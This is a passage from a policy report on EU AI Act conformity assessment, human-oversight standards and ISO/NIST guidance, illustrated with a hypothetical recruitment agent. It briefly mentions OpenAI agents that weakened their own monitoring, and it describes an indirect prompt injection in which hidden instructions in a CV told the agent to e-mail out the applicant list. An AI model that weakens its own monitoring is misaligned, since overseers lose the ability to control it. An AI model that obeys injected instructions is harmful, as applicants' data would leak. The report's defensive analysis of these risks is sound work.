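Application 305 contained an indirect prompt injection, as defined in CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026). In this type of attack, the attacker hides instructions in data that the system later processes, instead of entering them into the system directly.

The attack failed because a separate program blocked the e-mail. If the limit had been a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model that had just obeyed the attacker would have had to enforce it. Permissions therefore belong outside the model for the same reason the stop function does.

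The draft's public headings don't mention permissions, so the idea that the standard will lead providers to this solution is an inference. The solution would fit the definitions, though. CEN-CENELEC describes a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack. *prEN 18282* defines an operational vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a system's environment, configuration or use, which could well include an e-mail account that the agent doesn't need.

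But the draft may leave two gaps. First, it covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional IT security to other standards. Access rights are a conventional subject, so a provider could assume they fall outside its responsibility. Second, the draft concerns attacks by third parties. An agent that oversteps its task without an attacker, like the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, isn't clearly a cybersecurity case. The same permission program would stop both attacks and overstepping, so the provider should enter it in the risk file as a general risk control, not only as a defence against attacks.

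The cybersecurity standard's contents list suggests little detail on agents. Threats to generative models, the kind inside most agents, have one heading of about a page at most, while data poisoning and model poisoning each have five sub-headings. The clause on testing looks more useful, with headings for red-team tests and acceptance criteria. For example, an assessor could plant hidden instructions in 100 CVs and count how many forbidden actions take effect. CEN-CENELEC says the standard doesn't replace requirements on human oversight.

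### The provider's quality system

Nannini and colleagues call EN 18286 the structural backbone of the suite. The adopted text is for sale, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft, is free to read in full. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286*, the standard is now primarily for providers of high-risk systems, a restriction the draft's scope did not include, and the scope no longer mentions improvement of the quality system. The logging draft refers to a later version in which at least one definition has a new number. The clauses in the table come from the October draft, and any of them may have changed.

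| Clause | Provider's duty | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Competence | Make sure its own staff are competent, and keep evidence | Designers understand how recruiters work |
| 8.3.2 System requirements | Turn legal requirements, including human oversight, into explicit and testable features | No e-mail leaves later than five seconds after a stop command |
| 8.4 Verification and validation | Test against numerical limits or other verifiable measures | Stop tests; trials with recruiters |
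| 9.2 Supply chain | Select, monitor and control suppliers | Checks on the company that supplies the model |
| 9.3 Changes | Review planned and unintended changes | New tools, permissions or memory |
| 9.4 Post-market monitoring | Track how well risk measures work in use | Unanswered alerts; complaints from applicants |
| 9.5 Serious incidents | Investigate and report within fixed periods | A discriminatory pattern in rejections |

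The competence clause applies to people who work under the provider's control, so it doesn't cover the employer's recruiter. The provider can reach the recruiter only through the instructions for use, which may have to prescribe organisational measures. Where the provider can't monitor the agent, it must consider recommending which skills the employer's monitoring staff should have.

Clause 8.3.2 comes closest to turning the legal duty into a testable requirement. "The recruiter can intervene effectively" does not meet the clause because nobody can verify it. A five-second limit would meet it, and so would a requirement that recruiters in a trial catch at least 80% of planted errors. The provider chooses which to write down, and the five-second limit is much easier to test.

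The difference between verification and validation should make that choice harder to defend. CEN-CENELEC defines verification as confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as also confirming that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. A stop test verifies that the system meets the five-second limit. To validate that limit, the provider has to ask whether a fast stop protects applicants if recruiters seldom notice that anything is wrong, which it can hardly answer without testing the system with recruiters.

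The supply chain clause is difficult to satisfy when the model runs on its maker's servers. The provider must document that its quality system still controls supplied components, yet the model maker may replace the model overnight. The new version might rank applicants better but express uncertainty differently, which would stop the alerts from working. A careful provider would negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes, and would repeat the oversight tests before switching to a new version.

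Clause 9.3 also allows for pre-determined changes, which the provider describes and tests in advance. CEN-CENELEC intended this for systems that keep learning, and an agent with a memory resembles them. The description should be narrow, because a broad one such as "The agent adapts to the employer's preferences" could cover an agent that learns to avoid applicants with career breaks. A better description would let the agent learn the employer's job titles, provided the invitation rate for each group stays within tested limits.

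In post-market monitoring, the provider can define a breach as a single event, a set of events over a period or a gradual shift. This suits agents, because a pattern can count as a breach even if each decision looks reasonable. For example, an agent might reject every applicant with a career break for five days, with a plausible reason each time. Other indicators are harder to interpret. If recruiters override 10% of flagged rejections in January and 4% in June, the agent may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped checking its decisions.

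A breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, so discriminatory rejections may qualify. Once the provider finds a causal link to the agent, or a reasonably plausible one, it must report the incident. The draft allows two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. It omits the two-day limit that Article 73 of the Act sets for widespread infringements, so a provider selling one agent in many countries shouldn't rely on the draft's deadlines alone.

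Annex ZA of the October draft lists Articles 11(1), 17 and 72, which cover technical documentation, quality management and post-market monitoring, but omits Article 14 on human oversight. If a provider has no cited standard for human oversight, clause 4.4.3 requires it to document and justify its own measures and supply objective evidence that they meet the requirement.

### A complete log and a missed error

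In the sample log, an engineer with a valid degree lost her chance of an interview, yet the record of her case is complete. It shows an alert, a decision by an authorised person and a rejection that waited the full day. The nine seconds the recruiter took to confirm the rejection look suspicious. If the recruiter had opened the CV and taken three minutes before confirming the same rejection, the log would look like evidence of careful work. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a silent defect had also made further checks.

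A complete record shows that people followed a procedure, but not that they would have caught an error, because in ordinary cases nobody has noted the right answer beside the decision. More detailed records may not help either. For example, a recruiter who knows that the employer counts quick confirmations can leave the CV open while answering e-mails.

The employer can find the missing answer by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 20 wrongful rejections of invented applicants into a month's alerts, much as in AESIA's forced-error mode, and the recruiter catches 12. That is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the recruiter caught 60% of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%.

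The provider can then correct its risk file, where it had assumed that the recruiter would judge every alert correctly, leaving two wrongful rejections a day. At a detection rate of 60%, the recruiter also lets through about three of the day's eight correctly flagged cases, bringing the total to about five wrongful rejections. The agent therefore exceeds the provider's own limit of three, even if the log records a human decision for every alert.

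## Who assesses conformity: providers and notified bodies

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and for most uses in Annex III the provider carries out the assessment itself. Suppose a trial before marketing had shown that five wrongful rejections a day would get past the recruiter, when the provider's own limit is three. The provider should improve the agent, but nobody outside the company has to see the trial result.

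### The decision path in Article 43

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system a procedure according to its use, and an agent's autonomy plays no part. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union rewrote the paragraph on regulated products and left the rules for Annex III systems alone. Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* prints the new wording together with the old. A provider can find its procedure by answering three questions in order:

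1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's procedure, which must also check the AI Act's requirements. This applies even if Annex III lists the use too.
2. If not, is it a biometric system? A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII). If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of the standard, it must go to a notified body.
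3. Does the system have any other use listed in Annex III? Then the provider uses internal control, without a notified body.

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to carry out conformity assessments. No notified body assesses the recruitment agent, or an agent that scores loan applicants or marks exams. Most high-risk agents therefore go on the market without an outside check of their human oversight.

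The provider of the recruitment agent can't opt for assessment by a notified body either. Article 43 prescribes internal control for recruitment systems, and the codes the Omnibus added for designating notified bodies cover only biometric systems among the Annex III uses. The provider could pay a private auditor or have its management system certified to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but neither would replace its own assessment.

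If no oversight standard has been cited, the provider of a biometric system has to convince a notified body that its oversight works, while the provider of the recruitment agent still assesses its own. If there is still no cited standard or common specification on oversight when the duties begin in December 2027, providers of new biometric agents will all need notified bodies at about the same time. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions.

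Regulated products usually get an outside assessment. If an agent that suggests diagnoses is a medical device requiring a notified body, that body checks compliance with Article 14 as part of assessing the device. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Union kept this option, but only for manufacturers who also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Manufacturers therefore cannot use it unless a standard or common specification covers human oversight.

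The European Union moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so most of the Act doesn't apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

Some deployers must also tell an authority about human oversight. Article 27, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will implement human oversight and send the results to the market surveillance authority, which doesn't have to approve them. This duty covers a city council that uses the recruitment agent, but not an ordinary private employer.

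### What a notified body examines

For example, an agent might look for banned fans on a football stadium's cameras and send stewards to them, in a country that permits this. Its provider has no cited oversight standard to apply, so the provider must use the procedure in *Annex VII* (Future of Life Institute).

The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system against Article 17. The provider's application must list every AI system the quality system covers and include the technical documentation for each. The provider must report later changes in the quality system to the notified body, which decides whether they require a reassessment.

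The notified body then examines the stadium agent's technical documentation. It may demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. For example, it might hire actors who resemble banned fans and check whether the agent ever sends a steward before two people have confirmed the match.

The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it, remotely if appropriate. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking conformity. An agent's provider often can't grant access to the model because it belongs to another company, so the provider's written agreement with the model maker should cover such access. When assessing human oversight, the notified body would learn more about whether a person can stop the agent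 by testing a working copy, connected to recorded camera footage and a dummy radio system, than by examining the model's parameters.

The notified body issues a certificate if the agent passes, and may attach conditions to it. Otherwise, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. According to Osborne Clarke's text, certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems, and the body can extend them after a reassessment. The body also carries out periodic audits, in which it may test the agent again. If the agent no longer complies, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a set deadline.

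### Designation and capacity

To become a notified body under the AI Act, an organisation applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It must be independent of the providers it assesses and their competitors, and may not advise them as a consultant. It also needs liability insurance and permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence.

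The authority uses the new codes to specify what the body may assess. For the diagnostic agent, the body needs the code for medical devices and at least one for the technology. An agent built on a general-purpose model fits the code for generative AI (AIH 0301). Agentic AI is listed under AIH 0401, which covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, so it isn't clear whether the body needs one of these codes or both. A careful authority would ask for evidence of both kinds of competence, because an assessor who can judge the text a model produces may never have tested whether an agent's long run stops safely.

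By December 2026, probably very few bodies, if any, had been designated under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation to begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices before August 2028. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and differences between countries, and says the late standards will make each assessment more complex.

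Its members have an interest in longer deadlines, but other sources also describe delays. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national authorities, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

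The Omnibus is meant to make assessment bodies available sooner. A body can now submit one application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if that law provides for this. Bodies already notified under a product law may assess high-risk AI in their sector if an authority has checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

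The recitals describe this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the Annex I duties begin. A body that had applied in time but was still waiting for a decision might then have to stop its assessments just as demand peaked. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so the power could also be read as lasting longer. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the designation procedure, according to a document on IPEX, a platform for EU and national parliaments, and could clarify the point there.

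### The recruitment agent under self-assessment

Under Annex VI, the recruitment agent's provider checks that its own quality system complies with Article 17. It also checks that the technical documentation shows the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring the agent after sale match that documentation.

The procedure is the same with or without a cited oversight standard, but the provider's argument differs.

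| | With a cited standard | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The clauses that Annex ZA matches with Article 14 | Article 14 itself |
| What the provider must show | That the agent meets those clauses, plus its own evidence for anything they don't cover | That a person can oversee the agent effectively |
| Argument for the one-day hold | The hold meets the clause on the reaction timeframe | A day is long enough, recruiters in a trial used it successfully, and less delay would have left too much risk |
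| If an authority disagrees | It has to disprove conformity where the presumption applies | The provider has to defend each choice |

Without a standard, the provider should explain why it didn't choose other measures, such as requiring approval of every candidate's rejection, and test whether recruiters catch errors planted in realistic batches. It can cite the draft oversight standard as evidence of what experts consider good practice. In some ways, this provider has to think harder about oversight than one with a standard. But a careless provider could write a few confident pages, and nobody would object before the launch.

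The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the agent in the EU database. For this agent, the marking means only that the provider itself has judged the agent compliant.

### What an authority can challenge later

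Market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, can examine the provider's file after the agent goes on sale. A complaint from an applicant, a serious incident report or a warning from the employer might prompt them to do so. They can demand the documentation and data sets and, as a last resort, the source code. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that bodies protecting fundamental rights can obtain documents through these authorities. An equality body could therefore ask for the provider's test results by gender.

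If the provider followed a cited standard, the authority can try to rebut the presumption of conformity, or challenge the provider's evidence on points the standard doesn't cover. It can also find shortcomings in the standard, which can lead to a review at EU level.

Without a standard, the authority can question the provider's reasoning directly. It might ask why three wrongful rejections a day are acceptable, or why the trial used experienced recruiters when most employers assign junior staff. Article 82 also lets an authority require measures when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

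An authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within at most 15 working days. The provider also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Which authority supervises the provider depends on who made the model. If one company or group develops both the model and the recruitment agent, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the provider. It can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If the provider buys its model from an unrelated company, a national authority is normally responsible. The employer generally stays under national supervision in both cases. When the AI Office supervises the provider, investigating one faulty rejection could therefore require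 both authorities. The AI Office would examine whether the controls work, and the national authority would examine whether the employer gave its recruiter time to use them.

Surveillance after sale is designed to find faults only once the agent is in use. If 20 employers use the agent and five wrongful rejections a day get through at each, it will wrongly reject 25,000 applicants in a year of 250 working days, and few of them will know they have grounds for complaint. Surveillance also depends on the authorities being able to investigate, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

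### When a change requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the agent as it was when it was assessed. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

| Change to the recruitment agent | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | A planned update that passes the documented tests | An unplanned update that expresses uncertainty differently, so that alerts stop appearing |
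| New tool | A read-only calendar of public holidays | An e-mail account that bypasses the one-day hold |
| Accumulated memory | The employer's job titles | A learned preference against career breaks |
| Gradual drift | Small shifts within tested limits | Shifts that together exceed a limit |

The meaning of "affects" is unclear. If a new tool improves accuracy by helping the agent read foreign degrees correctly, it would be odd to make the provider go through a new procedure. But the Act's recitals give a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, which suggests a low threshold. Replacing an agent's model can alter its behaviour far more than replacing the operating system, so a provider should treat an unplanned model change as substantial unless tests show otherwise.

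The stadium agent's provider must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, including changes it discovers by accident. The body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The recruitment agent's provider decides for itself whether a change is substantial and, if it finds that it is, also does the new assessment. If the employer makes a substantial modification, for instance by removing the hold, the employer becomes the provider and has to do the assessment.

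A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts pre-determined changes, such as learning an employer's job titles, if the technical documentation describes them. The definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, which could cover replacing the model, even though that isn't learning in the ordinary sense.

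Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but the provider can specify the tests that any replacement must pass, the limits it must stay within and how to return to the old version. For the recruitment agent, these tests should include a new trial of the alerts with recruiters. Such a plan is probably specific enough, but a sentence reserving the right to update the model is not. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which should settle how much detail a plan needs.

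Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties for such systems begin has to comply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years if its design never changed. Few agents will stay outside that long, because their makers often replace the models and the recitals treat a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. Still, the rule gives providers a reason to keep an old model and perhaps to postpone a safer one.

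### Drift that nobody can trace

Gradual drift is the hardest kind of change because nobody decides to make it. Suppose the provider has reduced wrongful rejections to two a day, and the agent's growing memory then raises the number by 3% a month. After 14 months the agent passes the provider's limit of three a day. Each month's increase is too small to notice, so a provider that compares each month with the previous one may never see a problem. It needs to compare the current agent with the version it assessed.

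Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift can't currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. Whether they are right depends on what "untraceable" means.

The claim is correct if the provider can't detect changes in the agent's behaviour. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and a provider can't show that behaviour is consistent if it can't measure it. The provider also can't tell when a substantial modification has occurred. Similarly, a recruiter who learned in January what the agent normally does can't recognise an anomaly in December if that normal behaviour has since changed.

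The claim is too strong if the provider can detect the drift but can't explain it. The Act permits systems that continue to learn and doesn't require providers to explain every internal change. The provider needs evidence that the agent's behaviour stays within assessed limits, which it can obtain without knowing what caused the drift.

A provider can check for drift by running a copy of the agent each week on the same 500 archived applications, so that the test doesn't add to the agent's own memory. The provider first runs the assessed version twice to learn how much its decisions vary by chance. If six decisions usually differ between those runs, and the current version differs from the assessed one in 30, the agent has probably drifted. A recruiter can review those 30 cases in an hour and a half. If they show a pattern, the provider can restore an earlier memory and pause the agent while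 investigating.

This method has limits. An archive from last year contains no applications for new kinds of jobs, and a pattern that affects a small group may not show up among 500 people. The provider also can't rerun the assessed version if the model maker has withdrawn it, so it should save the original results. Even if the agent stays the same, a change in the applicants can make it fail its requirements. This isn't a modification of the system, but the provider still has to correct the agent.

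Nannini and colleagues are therefore right about agents whose drift nobody can detect, but a provider can often avoid building such an agent. It can keep the model version fixed, make the memory readable by people, and save copies regularly. A provider that does none of this has chosen an agent it can't assess, and selling it for recruitment would be hard to justify.

### Should outsiders assess agents?

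One argument for a notified body is that the provider has a conflict of interest. Under the draft risk management standard, the recruitment agent's provider sets the limit for wrongful rejections, designs the test and judges the result. If five wrongful rejections a day get through when the limit is three, the provider can improve the agent, which costs money, or raise the limit and write a new justification. An outside assessor wouldn't gain from an early launch and could insist on trials with recruiters if the provider had tested only the stop button. Applicants can't protect themselves by choosing a better agent, because the employer chooses it.

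The present division is also hard to justify by the size of the harm. Outsiders assess many medical devices that affect a few hundred patients, while no outsider assesses a recruitment agent that rejects more than 100,000 people a year at a single employer. Medical devices warrant more care because errors can kill, but that doesn't mean recruitment needs no outside check.

There are good arguments against requiring outside assessment. With hardly any designated bodies, a requirement in 2027 would delay careful providers as well as careless ones. Assessors would also have no finished oversight standard, so two bodies might reach opposite conclusions about the same one-day hold. Notified bodies have their own conflict of interest, because providers choose them and normally pay them, and a strict body may lose customers. The cost of assessment would also burden small providers most.

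A certificate can last four years, but an agent's model may change several times a year. Even urgent safety corrections have to wait if the notified body examines every change, but examining only a few soon leaves the certificate out of date. Plans for future changes would ease this problem, because the notified body could approve the tests and limits once and check the results in its audits.

A notified body wouldn't assess all of human oversight either. It assesses the provider and the product before sale, so it can't check whether a particular employer will later give its recruiter an hour and 40 minutes a day to handle alerts. It could at least find out whether ordinary recruiters can handle them in that time.

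The Commission can extend the notified body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other Annex III uses without new legislation, although Parliament or the Council could block the change. It must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Neither factor supports a full extension now, since the duties don't apply yet and there are hardly any notified bodies yet.

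A limited extension would make more sense once an oversight standard has been cited. For agents that take actions affecting people without prior approval, a notified body could test the stop function and run a trial in which recruiters face planted errors, and leave the rest of the file to the provider. This would need far fewer assessors than the full procedure and would put the outside check where the provider has the most freedom to choose an easy test.

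## How ISO and NIST approach oversight of agents

Until JTC 21 finishes the European oversight standard, the provider of the recruitment agent has to design its own tests, and it may draw on work by ISO and NIST. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes AI standards with the electrotechnical body IEC in a joint committee called SC 42. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency that publishes frameworks, security controls and test methods. An ISO standard can give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission then cites it. NIST documents have no such route, but a provider can still use them as evidence of good practice.

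### Product, organisation or advice

Some standards set requirements for a product, for example that an agent must send no e-mail more than five seconds after a stop command. An assessor who tests this learns something about the agent. The Commission asked for product requirements on human oversight, and prEN 18229-3 contains the draft requirements.

A management system standard sets requirements for an organisation. It might require a company to put someone in charge of AI risks, train its staff and review its performance every year. An auditor can confirm that the company does all this without testing whether the agent's stop button works.

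Guidance contains only recommendations, which standards writers mark with "should", reserving "shall" for requirements. A provider can learn a great deal from guidance, but an assessor can't strictly find that the provider conforms to it, because it sets no requirements. At most, the assessor can conclude that the provider considered the advice and had reasons for what it did.

Buyers can easily confuse the three, since all may have an official number and "artificial intelligence" in the title. If a salesperson tells the employer that a recruitment agent "follows ISO and NIST standards", the employer should ask which documents the salesperson means and whether anyone tested the agent itself.

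### ISO on controllability and human oversight

ISO/IEC TS 8200, which appeared in 2024, deals with controllability, the property that lets a person or another outside party intervene in how an AI system works. It covers four subjects:

- whether someone can observe the system's state and move it into a different one;
- how control passes from the system to whoever takes over, and what this costs;
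- how to deal with uncertainty during the handover;
- how to verify and validate these functions.

All four matter when a recruiter stops the agent after 200 rejections. The recruiter needs to see which of the 500 applicants have already heard from the employer. Taking over takes 25 hours of work if the rejections are still in the outbox. During the handover, nobody may know whether the mail server has sent the last few messages. A provider that worked through these points before marketing the agent would have a much better stop function than one that only added a button.

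TS 8200 is closest to the product documents because it concerns the properties of a system. It is a technical specification (TS), a type of document that ISO uses when a subject is still developing. An assessor who found that an agent followed it could conclude that a person can take control of the agent, and roughly what resources that requires. This would be useful evidence for points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), on overriding and stopping. It would be little help with point (b), on automation bias, because a recruiter can have full control of an agent and still not notice that it needs stopping.

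ISO/IEC 42105 adds more on the human side of oversight. Its draft scope, which ISO/IEC (2025) published with the ballot notice, describes human oversight as "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and the document as an extension of TS 8200. The title of ISO/IEC 42105 describes it as guidance, whereas the scope of prEN 18229-3 includes both requirements and guidance, according to the standards website StandICT.eu.

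The international draft isn't finished either. The ballot opened on 24 November 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German comment period. The British Standards Institution's page *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025) still listed it as a draft for comment in June, and ISO doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

prEN 18229-3 has to concern the product, whereas the guidance in ISO/IEC 42105 is for all types of organisation and covers a system's whole life cycle. It can therefore include advice for the employer on staffing, shifts and authority, which the employer could use to meet its duty under Article 26 to support its overseers. But if the employer gave the recruiter 20 minutes a day for alerts that take an hour and 40 minutes, an authority could penalise it only under the Act, not for ignoring the ISO guidance.

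The provider could also cite the finished guidance in its technical documentation, since an international consensus document is reasonable evidence of accepted good practice. Neither the title nor the scope mentions agents, and the guidance would be weaker evidence for an agent than for a CV-scoring program unless the final text covers long agent runs.

A proposed ISO standard may concern AI agents. A list of proposals that ISO (2026) circulated for August includes ISO/NP 26983, "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness". It comes from the committee on distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and members had until 30 October to vote on whether to start the project. The title doesn't make clear whether "agent" means an AI agent. Even if it does and members approved the project, the timeframe listed for such a project is 36 months, so a finished standard would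 probably come well after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known ISO document on AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. Independent certifiers can audit a company against the standard and certify it. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, these certificates became more credible in the second half of 2025, after ISO and IEC set rules for the certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006.

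The same handbook reports that Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025. In Anthropic's later experiment with its coding agent, only 13.6% of the paid testers refused a dangerous command. These facts are consistent because the certifier examines how a company manages AI, not how alert its users are. A good management system might well lead a company to run such an experiment, but the certificate doesn't depend on the result.

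In May 2024, the Commission's AI Office said that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the adopted Act. JTC 21 therefore developed its own European standard, Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article about the draft quality management standard. He describes two differences that help explain the office's judgement.

One difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and a harmonised standard is how much the company may choose. ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls in an annex, and an organisation selects those it considers necessary and justifies leaving out the rest. A harmonised standard cannot give the provider this discretion. Suppose the provider of the recruitment agent decides that its risks don't justify a particular control on human oversight. It could record its reasons and still be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act requires it to meet Article 14 whatever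 it thinks of the risks, although the measures can be proportionate to them.

The other difference is that quality in the European standard means, as Leon Smith puts it, compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. This surprises people who know quality management from elsewhere. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can set many of its own objectives. It might measure success by how quickly its customers fill vacancies, and run an excellent system for filling them quickly.

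The standard's number has since become more confusing. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC put the ISO text to their own enquiry as *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, and the Slovenian edition from SIST (2026) now has the prefix EN. The prefix means only that the European bodies have adopted the document, and adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity.

Unlike EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the employer can adopt it too. It sets requirements for resources and staff competence, parts of oversight that a product standard can't cover. An auditor could ask the employer how it decided on the recruiter's workload and what it did when alerts went unanswered. A favourable audit could show that the employer has a procedure for such problems, but not that an hour and 40 minutes a day is enough. A provider already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can also reuse part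 of that work for EN 18286, because the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps its structure to the ISO/IEC standard.

### NIST's general framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework recommends that an organisation define who is responsible for overseeing a system, and define, assess and document how the oversight works. The organisation should also make sure that its operators are proficient. It should have mechanisms for overriding or deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended, and assign people to use them.

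These recommendations resemble Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but organisations don't have to prove that they follow them. NIST doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so each organisation decides how well its oversight has to work. If the recruitment agent's provider followed the whole framework, an assessor could conclude that the provider had thought about oversight and assigned responsibility for it, but still wouldn't know whether the recruiter misses three or 30 wrongful rejections a day.

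The framework defines harm broadly, including damage to a person's rights and economic opportunities and discrimination against groups, so it clearly covers an applicant who loses a fair chance of an interview. But NIST wrote the framework before AI agents were common, and it contains no advice specific to systems that carry out long runs by themselves.

### NIST's projects on agents

NIST's newer work concentrates on security. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. The notice lists hijacking, backdoor attacks and "other exploits" as the dangers (NIST, 2026). Hijacking is an attack like the one in application 305, where hidden instructions in a CV told the agent to send out the applicant list.

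The next month, CAISI launched a wider programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Human oversight is not one of them. The programme's aims include public trust in agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Its webpage, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes plans for voluntary guidelines and security evaluations that would, among other things, help consumers compare agents.

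The project on identity and authorisation is the most useful for an agent's provider. Identity means that a computer system can tell which person or program is acting, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies how they identify agents and which existing standards they could adapt. An August blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, then set out the main mistakes the agency had seen or heard about from commenters:

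| Common practice | Problem | What the recruitment agent could have instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a person's login | Nobody can tell who acted | An account of its own, linked to the recruiter who started the run |
| The agent has a key that never expires | Anyone who obtains the key can use it | A credential that expires when the run ends |
| The agent has broad access | It may find unexpected and damaging ways to reach its goal | Read access to applications and write access to the outbox |
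| The agent asks a person for permission all the time | People click "allow" without thinking | Approval of a plan for the run, and questions only about doubtful cases |

The examples in the last column apply NIST's advice to the recruitment agent. NIST's work on agents comes closest to the subject of Article 14 in the last row. NIST calls the problem in that row "consent fatigue" and compares it with attacks that send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. This fits the results from coding agents, whose users approve nearly everything. NIST also warns about agents that can ask a person for further input during a task, because such an agent might ask for a password. Attackers could then target the employer through the channel the recruiter uses to oversee the agent.

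A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Booth wrote it with three colleagues.

NIST is also preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and companies may. The page for the overlays project, formerly called COSAiS, is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. The recruitment agent would move from the first to the second if it began to hand interview scheduling to another agent.

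| Project | Main published steps | What NIST has announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launch in February 2026, after the request for information in January | Research, guidelines and other results |
| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper in February 2026; blog posts in August and October | An online resource hub and NIST publications |
| Control overlays | General concept paper in August 2025; outline for predictive AI in January 2026 | Overlays for single agents and for multiple agents |

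NIST's overlays page, last updated on 20 October 2026, listed no draft for either kind of agent. A provider can therefore take good advice from these projects but can't yet test an agent against a finished NIST overlay.

### The documents compared

The ISO and NIST documents don't divide the work between provider and deployer the way the AI Act does. The table compares them for the recruitment agent. The entries for the two unfinished oversight drafts are based on the drafts' scopes and, for prEN 18229-3, also on its headings.

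| | Article 14 and prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC TS 8200 and 42105 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | NIST agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
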